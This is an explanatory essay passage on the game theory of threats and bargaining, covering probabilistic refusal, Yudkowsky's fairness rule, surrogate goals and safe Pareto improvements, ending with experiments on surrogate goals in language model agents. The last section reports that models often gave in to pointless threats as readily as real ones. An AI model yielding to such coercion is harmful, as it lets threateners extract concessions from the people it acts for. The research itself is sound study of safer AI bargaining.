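His expected payoff from threatening is negative if g, the probability that she gives in, is below 100/104, or about 96 per cent. A target who refuses only 4 times in 100 therefore deters him. So does a population in which he knows that 4 per cent of members ignore threats but can't tell which. Her policy matters a great deal if he threatens her by mistake.

| How she responds to threats | His average gain from a threat | Her average loss if he makes one |
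|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | +4 | 4 |
| Refuses 4% of the time | −0.16 | 7.84 |
| Always refuses | −100 | 100 |

With the middle policy, Parfit's islander would have had a 96 per cent chance of surviving the fatal coconut.

If giving in once means working for him permanently, he gains 40 instead of 4. He then loses on average by threatening her only if g, the probability that she gives in, is below 100/140, or about 71 per cent. This assumes she chooses at random once and keeps to that choice. If she chooses again at every new threat, a 4 per cent chance of refusal each time is enough, even if the demands never end, because he loses on average from each threat and a success only lets him make another.

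More generally, suppose the threatener gains G if the target gives in and loses L if he carries out the threat. To deter him, she has to give in with a probability below L/(L + G). If he demands 4 and would lose only 1 by harming her, she has to give in less than 20 per cent of the time. If he would lose nothing, even certain refusal would not deter him.

A small chance of refusal is hard to prove from a record. Someone who refuses 4 per cent of threats has a 44 per cent chance of giving in to twenty in a row, so her record may look the same as that of someone who always gives in. The threatener therefore has to be able to read her policy directly. If he thinks there is only an even chance that she would follow it, she has to refuse nearly 8 per cent of the time.

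She still needs a way to bind herself to her random choice. If the choice is to refuse, she would lose 100 by obeying it and 4 by ignoring it. A machine could make the choice and act on it before she could overrule it.

### Dividing ten units

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A proposer who knows that the responder cares only about money offers her almost nothing. If he knows that she rejects anything below half, he does best to offer half. But she gets nothing whenever a proposer offers less anyway.

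Eliezer Yudkowsky described a less wasteful rule in a long work of fiction, in which children learn it by dividing 12 sweets. Suppose there are 10 units and the responder thinks an equal split is fair. A proposer who offers her x, where x is below 5, keeps 10 − x if she accepts. If she accepts with probability p, he averages p(10 − x), whereas an equal split would give him 5 for certain. A low offer therefore leaves him worse off if

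p(10 − x) < 5, or p < 5/(10 − x).

She accepts with a probability just below this limit.

| Offer to her | How often she accepts | Her average payoff | Her payoff if she always rejects unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.56 | 0 |

The proposer averages slightly less than 5 in every row, so he has no reason to make a low offer. A simpler rule would be for her to accept with a probability equal to the share he offers. An equal split would still be his best proposal, but she would accept an offer of 4 only 40 per cent of the time and reject an equal split half the time.

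In 2024 Mikhail Samin extended Yudkowsky's rule to threats. The target works out what the threatener would get from a fair outcome, then gives in just rarely enough that the threatener would average less by demanding more. Samin's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerved, each would average 2. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time, and the committed driver will still average less than 2. On the island, the fair outcome gives the threatener 0, so the same method gives the limit of 96 per cent.

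### When proposers know who rejects low offers

Rejecting low offers can discourage them only if proposers know about it. In *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) modelled how behaviour in the game evolves. They found that fair division emerges if proposers can get some information about which deals a responder has accepted before. By contrast, in *The spatial ultimatum game*, Page, Nowak and Sigmund found that natural selection favours the unfair split in a basic version of the game where the players' locations don't matter.

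Whether a responder gains from rejecting low offers depends on how many proposers know that she does so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proposers offer 1 to a stranger but 5 to a responder who they know rejects anything less. If a share w of proposers know her record, she averages 5w, while someone who accepts everything gets 1. Rejecting low offers therefore earns her more if w is above 20 per cent.

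A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule would find it harder to build such a record. She accepts more than half of all offers of 1, and a proposer who had heard only that she once accepted 1 would expect her to accept it again.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on a rejection ending the bargaining. If the proposer can try again, and the responder applies the rule afresh each time, he can offer her 1, then 2, 3, 4 and finally 5, stopping when she accepts. He averages 8.3 and she averages 1.7. If she instead rejects every unfair offer after her first rejection, he can offer 1 and then 5, for an average of 7.2.

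To be safe, she would have to reject every unfair offer that a fair one might follow, and choose at random only when she faces his last offer, but she may not know which offer is the last. A proposer can also honestly raise his offer, for example because he has learned that the goods are worth more than he thought, and she can't easily distinguish this from a tactic. The island bomb allows only one attempt, but a threatener who takes small steps can make many.

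The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. In the last section, one agent insisted on 6.67 of the 10 units and the other on 5, so they were certain to fight. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the second agent would accept the 3.33 on offer just under 75 per cent of the time, so they would fight only about one time in four. If the first agent thought it deserved 9, they would fight about 45 per cent of the time. An agent that revised its idea of fairness after repeated failures would lose less to conflict, but others could then profit by holding out until it did.

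Some threateners don't respond to incentives. Refusing to pay tax 4 per cent of the time won't persuade a government to stop collecting it, because nearly everybody else pays. A target who doesn't know what the threatener stands to lose also can't work out how often to refuse. Samin thinks she should refuse if she knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, but that would be disastrous if the threat turned out to be a warning. When a threatener on the island ignores her policy, however, refusing 4 per cent of the time adds less than 4 to her average loss, while refusing every time adds 96.

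### Surrogate goals

A target can try to make fulfilled threats less harmful without changing how often she gives in. She can do this by coming to care about something that doesn't matter to her now, in the hope that people will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016 while at the centre, which researches conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in 2017, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

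In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes herself so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across to exist. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives. Baumann chose an odd object because it would hardly ever affect her decisions when nobody was threatening her.

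Suppose the threatener on the island has a boat worth 100 to him and nothing to the target. She makes herself dread him sinking it as much as she dreads the bomb, and she gives in to either threat 97 per cent of the time, which is slightly too often to deter him.

| What he threatens to do | His average gain | Her average loss, by her original values |
|---|---|---|
| Explode the bomb | 0.88 | 6.88 |
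| Sink his boat | 0.88 | 3.88 |

She still loses 3.88 by giving in so often, but no longer risks death. He can expect the same gain from either threat, so he has no reason to object to the change.

### Keeping the threatener willing

The threatener has no reason to prefer the boat threat either, so he might keep making the bomb threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the target could give in slightly less often to threats against what she originally cared about, but warns that this could backfire if a threatener fails to notice her surrogate goal.

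He has to lose about as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original. If the boat were worth only 10 to him, he would gain 3.58 on average by threatening to sink it, and this would attract people who would otherwise have left her alone. If it were worth 500, he would keep threatening her with the bomb. Baumann points out that the costs may change, since advances in mining could make platinum spheres cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other side.

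The target must also give in as often as before. She may be tempted to refuse more often now that refusing can't kill her. If she refused 10 per cent of the time, he would lose 6.4 on average from the boat threat, and he would have been better off if she had never adopted the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls one version of this requirement "participation independence", which means that an agent's demands should be the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement.

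Finally, the threatener has to believe that she has changed. If he doesn't, he will threaten her with the bomb, and she will be no worse off than before. But once she dreads losing the boat, she has a reason to hide that fear, because people could use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. She would also have a reason to replace the boat in turn with something else harmless, so she has to commit to keeping the first surrogate goal.

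Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave threateners no worse off, mainly because they might otherwise punish people for adopting one. A commitment to refuse all threats takes away threateners' income, so they may try to deter people from making one by harming what those people originally cared about. Threateners have no such reason to punish someone for adopting a surrogate goal that leaves their prospects unchanged. Baumann also wants the goal not to make threats more profitable, since that would encourage extortion.

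### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call an improvement safe if it is certain to leave nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Surrogate goals are a special case, in which only one side has to change what it cares about.

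In the main example, two countries want the same desert for its oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both send one. If both also claim the desert, they go to war.

The two governments can instead tell their commissions to send no army and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the first country's payoff first.

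| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Result without armies | How the unarmed commissions value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The unarmed commissions act on the same numbers as the armed ones, so they should claim the desert in the same circumstances. When both claim it, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In one equilibrium, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time and they clash one time in 16, so the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The instructions leave each country 4 better off if the commissions clash and no worse off if they don't, so the governments don't have to know how often clashes will happen.

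A country with an army would get 5 against an unarmed one, which would get −5, so each government has to make its instructions depend on the other's. Programs that read each other can do this. Each program uses the new instructions if the other does too, and otherwise sends an army and claims the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their choice. They also assume that the commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way. This last assumption is easier to doubt. Schelling pointed out that people often use names and context to coordinate, and these differ between the two games. A commission that knows there will be no war may also take more risks, unless the government pays it according to the values in the last column.

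### Getting both sides to agree

An agreement that makes a clash less harmful can encourage both sides to demand more. Suppose the two people on the island agree that if both have bound themselves, they will toss a coin to decide between slavery and freedom instead of exploding the bomb. Each would then have much less to fear from binding themselves. A threatener who would otherwise have backed down might now make the threat, so the target may be worse off for having agreed.

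*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that compute how they would have bargained, then replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that under the paper's conditions, each agent prefers to take part and does at least as well as if it had given in completely. On the island, the target would then never lose more than 4. But the agents must be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and they must believe that opponents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. The centre considers it an open question how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

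Other researchers look for agreements that are easier to enforce. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a 2025 paper on safe Pareto improvements, relies on commitments that others can check afterwards. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players first commit to the real actions and payments that will follow each possible result of a version of their game on paper, then play that version.

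In one scheme, an outsider pays for the improvement. Suppose two drivers playing chicken lose 9 each if neither swerves and get 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. They commit in advance to play the game on paper and let the result determine how they drive. If neither swerves on paper, both swerve in reality, but each pays the outsider 12, which leaves each at −9. Their incentives on paper are the same as in the real game. If the outsider expects each driver to go straight one time in six, he expects to collect the total of 24 one time in 36. He will pay up to 0.67 for this in advance, and the drivers split the money.

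In games with random payoffs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because one player could take more of the gain at the other's expense. If each player insists on a different improvement, they again have a bargaining problem to solve.

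### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like the original. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat that cost the threatener the same. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about him or to burn the same amount. A model with a surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

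Telling a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than training it on examples of the desired responses or translating the threat before asking for a response. In the translation method, a model identified the surrogate threat and translated it into the original, and then a fresh prompt asked for a response to the translation alone. This kept the model from refusing more often because it noticed that the surrogate threat was harmless. The translation method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The researchers did their training in 2024 on GPT-3.5, which is old by 2026, so newer models might need less help.

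The models' ordinary responses to threats also caused problems. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to prevent this, since a model that gives in to every threat isn't protecting a surrogate goal.
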